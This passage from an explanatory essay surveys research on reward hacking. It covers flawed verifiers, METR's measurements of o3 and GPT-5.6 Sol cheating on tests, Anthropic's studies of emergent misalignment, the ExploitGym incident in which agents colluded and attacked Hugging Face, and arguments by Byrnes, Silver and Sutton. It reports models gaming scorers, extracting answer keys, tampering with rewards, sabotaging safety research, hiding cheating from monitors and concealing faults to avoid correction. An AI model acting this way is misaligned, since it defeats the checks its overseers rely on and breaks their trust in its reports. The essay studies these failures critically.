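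Variety helps if the inspectors make different mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of kitchens the inspector opens the cupboards and gives a score of 1 to any robot that has hidden the mess. Always hiding the mess then earns an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, which is less than the 7 for cleaning. But a robot that can recognise the stricter inspectors can clean for them and hide the mess from everyone else, earning 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8. To make cleaning the better choice, the family would have to add enough strict inspectors and keep the robot from recognising them. The improvement comes from the stricter inspections, which correct the reward, and the extra kitchens contribute nothing by themselves.

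Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result for language models trained with an automatic checker. They assume that the checker never changes and accepts every correct answer, but may also accept some wrong ones. Under these assumptions, no monitor that uses only the training records can determine whether all the accepted answers are correct, however many problems the model attempts. If the checker accepts the same answers, the model receives the same rewards, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same records whether or not some of those answers are wrong.

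For the same reason, no correction based only on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A person who reads an accepted answer may see that it is nonsense, but she is using knowledge that the checker did not supply. Moya and colleagues show that audits that draw on such knowledge can support a correction that works.

An error in the reward is harmless if the agent never finds it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. But after fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which only 1.2% showed the exploit, the other six all learned to exploit it within 100 steps.

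### What experiments on variety have measured

The most direct test would be to give several groups of agents the same flawed reward, train each group on a different number of environments, and count how often each group exploits the flaw. Few experiments hold the reward fixed in this way, and the closest ones vary the selection of problems more than the number of environments.

Studies that do vary the number of training environments usually measure ability. *RLVE* (2025) trained language models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of automatically checked problem, and each larger collection led to better results on kinds the models had not practised. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) found that adding environments did not always help agents that work with images as well as text. Their success rate in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% after training in 60 environments and fell to 23.6%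 after training in 160, even though the total amount of training grew with the number of environments. Neither study shows whether the models became more or less likely to exploit a mistake in a check.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) held the reward fixed while training a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first taught the model to produce such answers occasionally, because otherwise it almost never did. They then trained it on either hard problems or the same number of easy ones.

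The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The researchers used GRPO with groups of eight answers. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, the boost that training gives each accepted answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a boost of about 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.7. A trick that fools the judge therefore gets a larger boost when the model can rarely solve the problem honestly.

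Lyu and colleagues could also predict which trick would take over. They multiplied how often the model produced each worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. The answer with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 runs, while predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in only six. The calculation is like *p* × *d* for CoinRun, except that here the pressure moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

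The experiment used one small model, and the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of five finished models, most of which cheated more as tasks became harder. If difficulty is the cause, a developer who widens training by adding problems at the edge of a model's ability may be adding the problems where cheating increases reward the most.

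*SimHack* (2026) also kept a loophole in place, letting a model overwrite the tests throughout, while changing which programming problems it saw and in what order. These experiments are therefore about when hacking begins, and can't show whether environments without the loophole would prevent it.

Practice at exploiting one reward can carry over to other tasks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to cheat at programming tasks, and it became 22.5% more sycophantic (inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy) without being rewarded for it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in sets of regulations. The best model trained only on realistic historical rules was over 15 percentage points better at finding loopholes in invented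 rules than models trained on the invented rules themselves. This suggests that realistic environments can teach a general skill at exploiting rules, though it is not a clean test of variety because the loopholes changed along with the rules.

More researchers have done the opposite, keeping the tasks the same and changing the quality of the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against an exact checker and a weakened one. The model had to explain decisions by naming the features they depended on. With the exact checker, its true score rose from 0.731 to 0.871. With the weakened checker, its measured score was 0.940, but its true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to list eight features when only three mattered, so that its list was sure to include enough of them.

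*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two imperfect graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one agreed on 92%. Training with the stronger grader produced less hacking, but the panel still rejected some of the answers that grader credited.

Repairing the environment can also reduce exploits without adding variety. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents before and after restricting file access and protecting the scoring process. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed about 83% of tasks in both cases.

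Training on more environments means having more rewards to repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, during one training run, its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, some of which had been leaking the answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run on several kinds of task, where agents copied leaked solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at one set of programming tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84% of the ones that earned a reward. Training on the other tasks had not stopped the copying, and the developers had to find and remove the leaks.

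## Do models trained in many environments still exploit their rewards?

Developers now train their leading language models on far more tasks than most of the experiments described so far, and the models still exploit weak checks. DeepSeek's report on one of its models, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives an idea of the scale. Besides other training, the company used reinforcement learning on more than 85,000 tasks in which the model acts as an agent with software tools:

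| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | synthetic |

Fixed rules scored the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, with adjustments for answer length and for mixing languages. For other tasks, a language model scored each answer against a rubric for that prompt.

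The general tasks came from 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. The agent collected data, wrote tools for using them and proposed a task. It also wrote one program to solve the task and another to check solutions. If the solution failed the check, the agent changed one of the two programs until the solution passed. It then made the task harder. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that follows a list of rules about hotels, restaurants and ticket prices.

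This procedure guarantees that the checker accepts the agent's own solution, but not that it rejects bad ones. DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model passed at least once in 100 attempts, which would include any task the model passed only by exploiting a faulty checker. If 1% of the 1,827 environments had such a fault, the model would train on about 18 faulty environments.

### How often o3 cheated

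In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring of its tests. It found hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

In one case, METR asked o3 to write a program that does a calculation quickly. o3's program found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. METR suggests that o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder.

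These were tests, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what the model had learned in training, where the tasks were presumably similar.

The model often knew that it was not doing what the user wanted. After it had planned the timing exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt of another task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

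| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs and could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that asking for intended methods increased hacking. But none of the instructions came close to stopping it, even though the model understood the intended behaviour, which is discouraging for designers. By contrast, METR paid human testers for high scores and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

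METR's counts may be too low. To test its methods, it searched one set of an older model's runs in two ways, by looking at suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The first search found three hacks and the second found four, with two in common. If each search misses hacks independently of the other, the total should be about

$$\frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

which is one more than the five that METR found. The numbers are tiny, and a hack subtle enough to escape both searches would add to the total.

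### Three measurements of one model

A year later, cheating had spoiled one of METR's main measurements. METR rates models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

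| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The treatment of cheating runs can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR discarded the four cheating runs, the rate would be three out of six, or 50%. With Sol, discarding cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

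METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The result also affects the evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because researchers usually judge by test scores whether training has produced broad abilities. If a model can raise its scores by cheating, some of what looks like new ability may be skill at exploiting tests rather than the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

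### Why these rates don't isolate breadth

Training on many tasks has evidently not stopped models from exploiting their scoring. Whether it makes them more likely to do so is much harder to determine. DeepSeek's task counts and METR's hacking rates are for different companies' models, which also differ in size, length of training and how carefully their developers removed faulty tasks. Isolating the effect of training on more tasks would require a controlled comparison like the one outlined in the previous section.

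Comparisons between more and less capable models have also given mixed results. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A test called ImpossibleBench gave a similar result, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, another test, more capable models hacked less. METR warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can change the rate of hacking, so figures from different tests are hard to compare.

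### What else a model learns by cheating

Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training also changes in other ways. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

One remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. It removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but left it in more complex tasks. This resembles the CoinRun results, where agents learned the right goal only if training included situations in which the right and wrong goals called for different actions. Training on short chats does not lower the reward of a model that behaves badly only during long tasks.

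In inoculation prompting, a more successful remedy, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The kitchen robot shows why this might help. Suppose the family tells it to clean the kitchen, and it hides the dirty pans and gets a high score from the inspector. Training has now rewarded it for ignoring the family's request. If the family had instead told it to get the highest score it could by any trick, hiding the pans would have earned the same score while following their instructions. The robot would then have had no practice at disobeying when the family later asked it to clean.

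The robot may learn different things in the two cases, even though the reward and the rewarded action are the same. This fits Turner's claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, since the instruction is part of the situation. It also means a designer can't predict what training will teach by looking only at the reward.

Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why inoculation prompting works, that it has known gaps, and that the Anthropic researchers recommend it as one defence among several. It also does not fix the faulty reward, so the robot that hides pans with permission still has not learned to wash them, although the family can at least see where the inspection fails.

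In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might happen in a real training run if nobody made a serious effort to prevent hacking.

The model learned to hack in training and then did worse things in other settings. In simulated tests of its hacking skills, it attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

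But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader, or no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand, whereas the models in the 2025 study did sabotage safety research. Qi and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus as seeking reward within each episode, which makes it much closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser than the robot whose goal is just clear tables.

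Hacker-Opus is the best evidence here that exploiting rewards in training can cause harmful behaviour in new situations, because the same model can be compared before and after it learned to hack. However, the later version had also had much more reinforcement learning. A third copy, trained for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of using a wider variety of environments, though it does show that 80 different environments did not cancel out one another's faults when all of them could be hacked.

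### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test unrelated to that company. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, known as a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to know how capable its models were, so it ran them without many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

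Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

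METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to work out their flags without breaking into anything, but they had read about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for a way to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

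This failed attempt at reward tampering bears on the earlier dispute about what trained agents pursue. Cohen and colleagues assumed that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about where its reward comes from and act on them. Turner doubted that ordinary training would produce agents that care about reward in this way. The ExploitGym agents formed a detailed but incorrect hypothesis about their scorer, and hundreds of them acted on it at length. They might still have cared about passing the test for some reason other than the score itself.

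OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the test.

Impossible tasks were another cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR says some were impossible because the flaw the agents had to use could not give them access. The test's designers had not intended this, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw will give access.

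A reward for finishing gives an agent no reason to stop when a task is impossible. Suppose success earns 1 point. Let *p* be the agent's chance of an honest success, *q* its chance of passing by cheating, and *s* the reward for stopping and reporting a problem. The agent does best by stopping only if

$$s > \max(p, q)$$

If the task is impossible, *p* is 0. If stopping also earns nothing, any chance of cheating successfully makes cheating the better choice. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

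If stopping earns 0.3 on every task, an agent will also give up on a difficult task that it could have solved honestly 20% of the time. The designer therefore has to know which tasks are broken, and ExploitGym's designers did not know this about all of their tasks.

The incident doesn't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, and some that found it refused to take part. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall by more than a factor of 100 when a model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. METR's investigation was also limited, because the transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents were often unreliable.

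### Lower rates in newer models

Some newer models cheat less on tests designed to tempt them. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that no model can complete honestly. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

| Impossible task | Instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
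|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | none | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | do not hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | do not hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every case, and it responded more to the instruction than o3 had in METR's test.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

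These results count against the idea that hacking must get worse as models become more capable. They don't show that broader training reduced hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed many things between models. OpenAI had begun training its models specifically to stay within their permissions and to stop safely. If that training explains the improvement, it reduced hacking by correcting what the reward measured.

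Tests that find no failures can also miss rare ones. If a model behaves well in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, about 200 of 20,000 agents would fail, and the message board in July began with a single agent.

The harder question is whether a model has stopped cheating or has become better at hiding it. METR raised this concern in its 2025 report, and a calculation shows how the problem could arise. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a passing answer but takes away 1 point if a monitor catches the model cheating. The model solves the task honestly half the time, which earns 0.5 points on average, and both kinds of cheating always pass unless the monitor catches them:

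| Behaviour | Chance of being caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0% | 0.5 |
| Obvious cheating | 90% | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheating | 10% | 0.8 |

Training on this reward would eliminate obvious cheating and favour subtle cheating. The measured rate of hacking would fall, and the developer might believe the problem was nearly solved. METR thinks it is safer to use the monitor to find faults in the scoring and fix them, without punishing the model for what the monitor catches.

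The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises related doubts about Astra. It speculates, without proof, that Astra may have been trained on a paper that praises models whose reasoning is easy to monitor, and learned to write reasoning that looks easy to monitor.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because people could see it, and because OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which left it under less pressure to conceal its intentions. METR wrote that if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, it might worry more that they had learned to evade detection. Outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check, so METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't rule this out.

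## Can people supply what a simple reward leaves out?

METR's tests of o3 showed that a model can know what its user wants and cheat anyway. If a simple reward leaves out part of the intended behaviour, people have to supply that part some other way. Proposals for this differ in how much people must specify and in whether people can still correct a mistake after the agent has acted on it.

### Rewards from measured consequences

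Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), object to training agents on human prejudgement, meaning ratings people give before seeing an action's results. An expert might rate a fitness plan before anyone has tried it. An agent trained on such ratings can't go far beyond the expert, because a plan that works but looks wrong to the expert gets a low rating. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which are based on an action's results. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can rate its taste better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

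The essay repeats the 2021 argument that one such signal may be enough to produce broad intelligence. But Silver and Sutton accept that users don't seem able to steer an agent with one fixed signal, so they sketch a reward function that users can adjust. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports tune the network.

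Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. In the simplest case, the network adds up measured signals $s_i$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\max_{w}\ U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i s_i \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

At the lower level, the agent finds the policy $\pi_w$ that maximizes reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system changes the weights to raise the user's satisfaction *U*.

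Suppose the assistant controls a household robot and has three plans:

| Plan | Recorded steps (thousands) | Recorded sleep (hours) | User's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks late at night | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Walks at lunchtime | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Tracker strapped to a paint shaker | 50 | 8 | 1 |

If we leave out the paint shaker for now, and the reward is 1 point per thousand steps and nothing for sleep, late walks score 12 and lunchtime walks score 9. The user sleeps badly and complains, so the system adds 2 points for each hour of sleep. Lunchtime walks now score 25 and late walks 22, and the user is happy. The user never had to work out how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, and a few complaints could guide months of learning.

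Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone games the system. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

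### The fitness assistant's other options

The paint shaker comes from Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. With the adjusted weights, it earns 66 points. The user's complaint reveals the problem, but the upper level can't solve it by reweighting sleep and steps. The shaker produces as much recorded sleep as lunchtime walks do, and more recorded steps, so it scores higher whenever steps have any positive weight. If steps have no weight, the assistant has no reason to get the user walking.

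A designer could add heart rate, which a paint shaker doesn't raise. But Byrnes gives other examples that would pass this check, such as an assistant that forces the user to exercise under threat of death. He imagines a system choosing weights for 100 measurements and calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit", arguing that every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour in a capable enough agent.

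Silver and Sutton have a partial answer, because their network also receives the agent's conversations with the user and could withhold all reward whenever the user objects. Byrnes replies that an agent could then earn reward by forcing or manipulating the user into not objecting. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how the two levels fit together.

Developers already deal with bad rewards by training an agent, watching it, and changing the reward if they dislike the result. Byrnes's deeper objection is to relying on this method, which he expects to keep working for quite a while and then fail once agents plan well enough to treat the developers' corrections as obstacles.

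The fitness example shows why. Suppose the user would discover the shaker after 10 days and change the reward, after which the assistant would go back to lunchtime walks. Judged by its present reward over 100 days, being discovered gives the assistant

$$10 \times 66 + 90 \times 25 = 2{,}910$$

If the assistant can hide the shaker by giving up 5 points a day, it gets 100 × 61 = 6,100 points. An assistant that looks only one day ahead has no reason to hide the shaker, since doing so gives it 61 points instead of 66. Byrnes agrees that short horizons would help, but they would also remove the long-term planning that the essay presents as a main attraction of such agents.

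The calculation assumes that the assistant judges the future by its present reward, which Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference whether an agent reasons about its reward or has come to value the things that earned it reward. An assistant that wanted high step counts for their own sake would still get less of what it wanted if the user changed its goal.

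He is less worried about current language models, because they learn most of their behaviour by predicting human text and pick up ordinary human kindness and norms along the way. That text already gives them a lot of information about intended behaviour. Agents that learn mainly from their own experience would have much less of this information, so the reward would have to supply the rest.

### Three replies to Byrnes

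Several commenters on Byrnes's post defended parts of the original proposal. One thought a sympathetic reader of Silver would say that the sketch is incomplete, but that researchers will have time to improve it before AI systems can do irreversible damage. This is plausible, since engineers rarely get a design right the first time. It also requires that a solution exists and that early failures resemble later ones, yet developers can learn little about an assistant that can hide a paint shaker by studying one that can't yet do so.

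Another commenter objected that ordinary human feedback would prevent the failures in the examples. An assistant that tried to force its user to exercise during training would get terrible ratings, so it would learn to avoid force long before it was strong enough to succeed. Byrnes replied that such early lessons may not hold in every situation, since AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad but still discovers positions where giving up the queen wins.

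The analogy works for agents that explore widely or plan well. But AlphaZero could safely try queen sacrifices in millions of games, while an assistant may be switched off after one clumsy attempt at coercion. The commenter's argument is therefore stronger for agents that learn mostly by trial and error than for agents that can work out in advance when force would succeed.

A third reply is that reward hacking is a safeguard, because developers would have to solve it before they could build dangerous systems. If AIs that do research learn to write papers that look good but describe methods that don't work, they won't be much use for building more powerful AI. Byrnes thinks developers could get around this with a button that gives the AI its reward. They would tell an AI to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had been in the bank for a while. People can tell whether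 an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, so they could reward many kinds of success without understanding the method. This would work until the AI could take control of the button.

Experience so far supports Byrnes on this point. Reward hacking has made the progress of models such as GPT-5.6 Sol harder to measure, but it has not stopped that progress.

Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for research on AI safety itself, because people often accept mistaken arguments there and have no measure, like a bank balance, that would show them the error. The commenter replied that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Their disagreement matters for every proposal that relies on people noticing mistakes.

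### Learning the reward from people's choices

People can compare examples of behaviour instead of choosing measurements. Developers show them pairs of answers or short clips and use their choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which one they will prefer. The developers then train the agent to score highly with this model. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it only requires people to recognise the better example.

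But a choice can be hard to interpret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. If she likes them, her assistant should cook them more often, and if she doesn't, it should look for healthier ice cream.

The usual method assumes that a person prefers the clip containing more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If *R* is the reward within a clip and *V* is the value the person expects after it ends, the paper models the chance of preferring clip *h* to clip *h′* as

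$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(R_h + V_h - R_{h'} - V_{h'}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability. A method that leaves out *V* will count it as reward.

The earlier example from this paper had a designer adding a small reward for an intermediate step. Here nobody adds one, and the learned reward contains it anyway. Suppose a robot waits an average of 100 steps for a spill, fills a bucket, cleans the floor and goes back to waiting. Filling the bucket costs 1 point and a clean floor is worth 100. If people compare clips one step long, the paper's theorem gives these learned rewards, with waiting set to zero:

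| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a spill | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a full bucket | −1 | 97 |
| Floor clean | 100 | 99 |

People rate the full bucket almost as highly as the clean floor, because the clean floor is only one step away. A robot that can stand and hold the bucket will earn 97 learned points a step, compared with about 2 for doing the job repeatedly. It loses a point at every step under the true reward, which is the worst it can do.

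Longer clips reduce the confusion but don't remove it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Good therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, so a learned reward may favour those short exercises. A cured patient leaves and the AI gets no more reward, so it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

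The paper acknowledges that a designer who saw this would fix it. The designer might then find another intermediate step with the same problem. As in the earlier example, the failure depends on a long wait before the agent can reach the real goal again.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Even a reward model that is right about nearly every answer can fail if training pushes hard enough. Developers therefore usually penalise a model for moving away from the version they started with. They maximise

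$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the base model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a health assistant gives vague advice 60% of the time, sound advice 39% and flattering nonsense 1%. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores vague and sound advice correctly but gives the nonsense a 2. As the penalty shrinks, the results change as follows:

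| Penalty $\lambda$ | Sound advice | Flattering nonsense | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 58% | 1.57 | −0.16 |

At first the assistant improves on both the reward model's score and the true value, because sound advice is common and replaces vague advice. Later its advice becomes mostly nonsense, and the score keeps rising while the true value falls below where it started.

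Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it, so they could measure both scores throughout optimisation without collecting human judgements. The imitating models' scores kept rising after the stand-in judge's score had peaked and begun to fall.

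*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the loss from training on an imperfect reward model. The errors enter the formula through $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, so their effect grows exponentially as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks. The nonsense is overrated by 3 points, which multiplies its relative weight by about 20 with a penalty of 1 and by about 160,000 with a penalty of 0.25.

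Their formula assumes perfect optimisation. In their experiments on summarising and safety, two common reinforcement learning methods gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the distance they moved from the base model. Actual training may therefore exploit a reward model less than the formula predicts. If a developer improves the training method but not the reward model, that exploitation could increase.

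Monteiro Paes and colleagues also study a common remedy, averaging several reward models. They prove that the loss shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with *n* models, so quadrupling the number of models would halve a loss that follows this rate. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If the people who compared the answers all enjoy flattery, every reward model will overrate it and averaging won't help. Part of the difficulty is that comparisons record which answer someone prefers, but not by how much.

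### Reading a written reward as evidence

A designer's written reward also contains more information than the numbers in it, because the designer had particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make use of this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). An agent that follows their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment it was written for, and stays uncertain about everything else. If *w* is the true reward, $\tilde w$ the written one and $\tilde M$ the design environment, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

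$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)\,P(w)$$

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the design environment, and that better behaviour makes a reward exponentially more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a robot carries kitchen scraps to a compost heap. In the garden its designer knows, it can follow a 10-metre path or cut 5 metres across the lawn. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each metre of path and −3 for each metre of lawn. The robot takes the path because that route totals −10, while the lawn totals −15.

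The written reward is good evidence that the designer cares about the lawn. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between a true lawn penalty of 3 a metre and one of 1, and the designer was choosing between a reward that leads to the path and one that leads to the lawn. If the true penalty were 1, the lawn route would lose only 5 points, and the reward that leads to the path would have been a poor choice. Since the designer chose that reward, the robot's confidence in the higher penalty rises from 50% to over 99%.

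Now the family moves to a garden with a bed of seedlings, which the robot can cross in 4 metres. The written reward has no entry for flower beds, so a robot that takes it literally crosses the bed for free. But the old garden had no flower bed, and the designer would have written the same reward whether flower beds were worthless or precious. The robot has learned nothing about them. Suppose it considers penalties of 0, 1 and 5 a metre equally likely:

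| Route | Written reward | Average over the possibilities | Worst possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 10 metres | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Flower bed, 4 metres | 0 | −8 | −20 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward but acts on the average of the possibilities still tramples the seedlings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the robot cautious, so it plans for bad possibilities and takes the path.

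The same reasoning applies to the kitchen inspector's score, which the designer tested only in a bare kitchen. A robot that considers keeping people out of a full house should recognise that the designer never meant the score to cover that option.

This approach can prevent a mistake before it happens, and people have to supply little beyond the reward and an account of where it was meant to apply. But it works only if the robot detects that something is new. If its camera classifies seedlings as lawn, the robot will apply the lawn penalty without extra caution. Caution is also a greater drawback in the rich environments the 2021 hypothesis needs, because hardly anything in them will have appeared in the design environment, and a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will not invent a better way to quarry pebbles.

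### Separate scores and regular reviews

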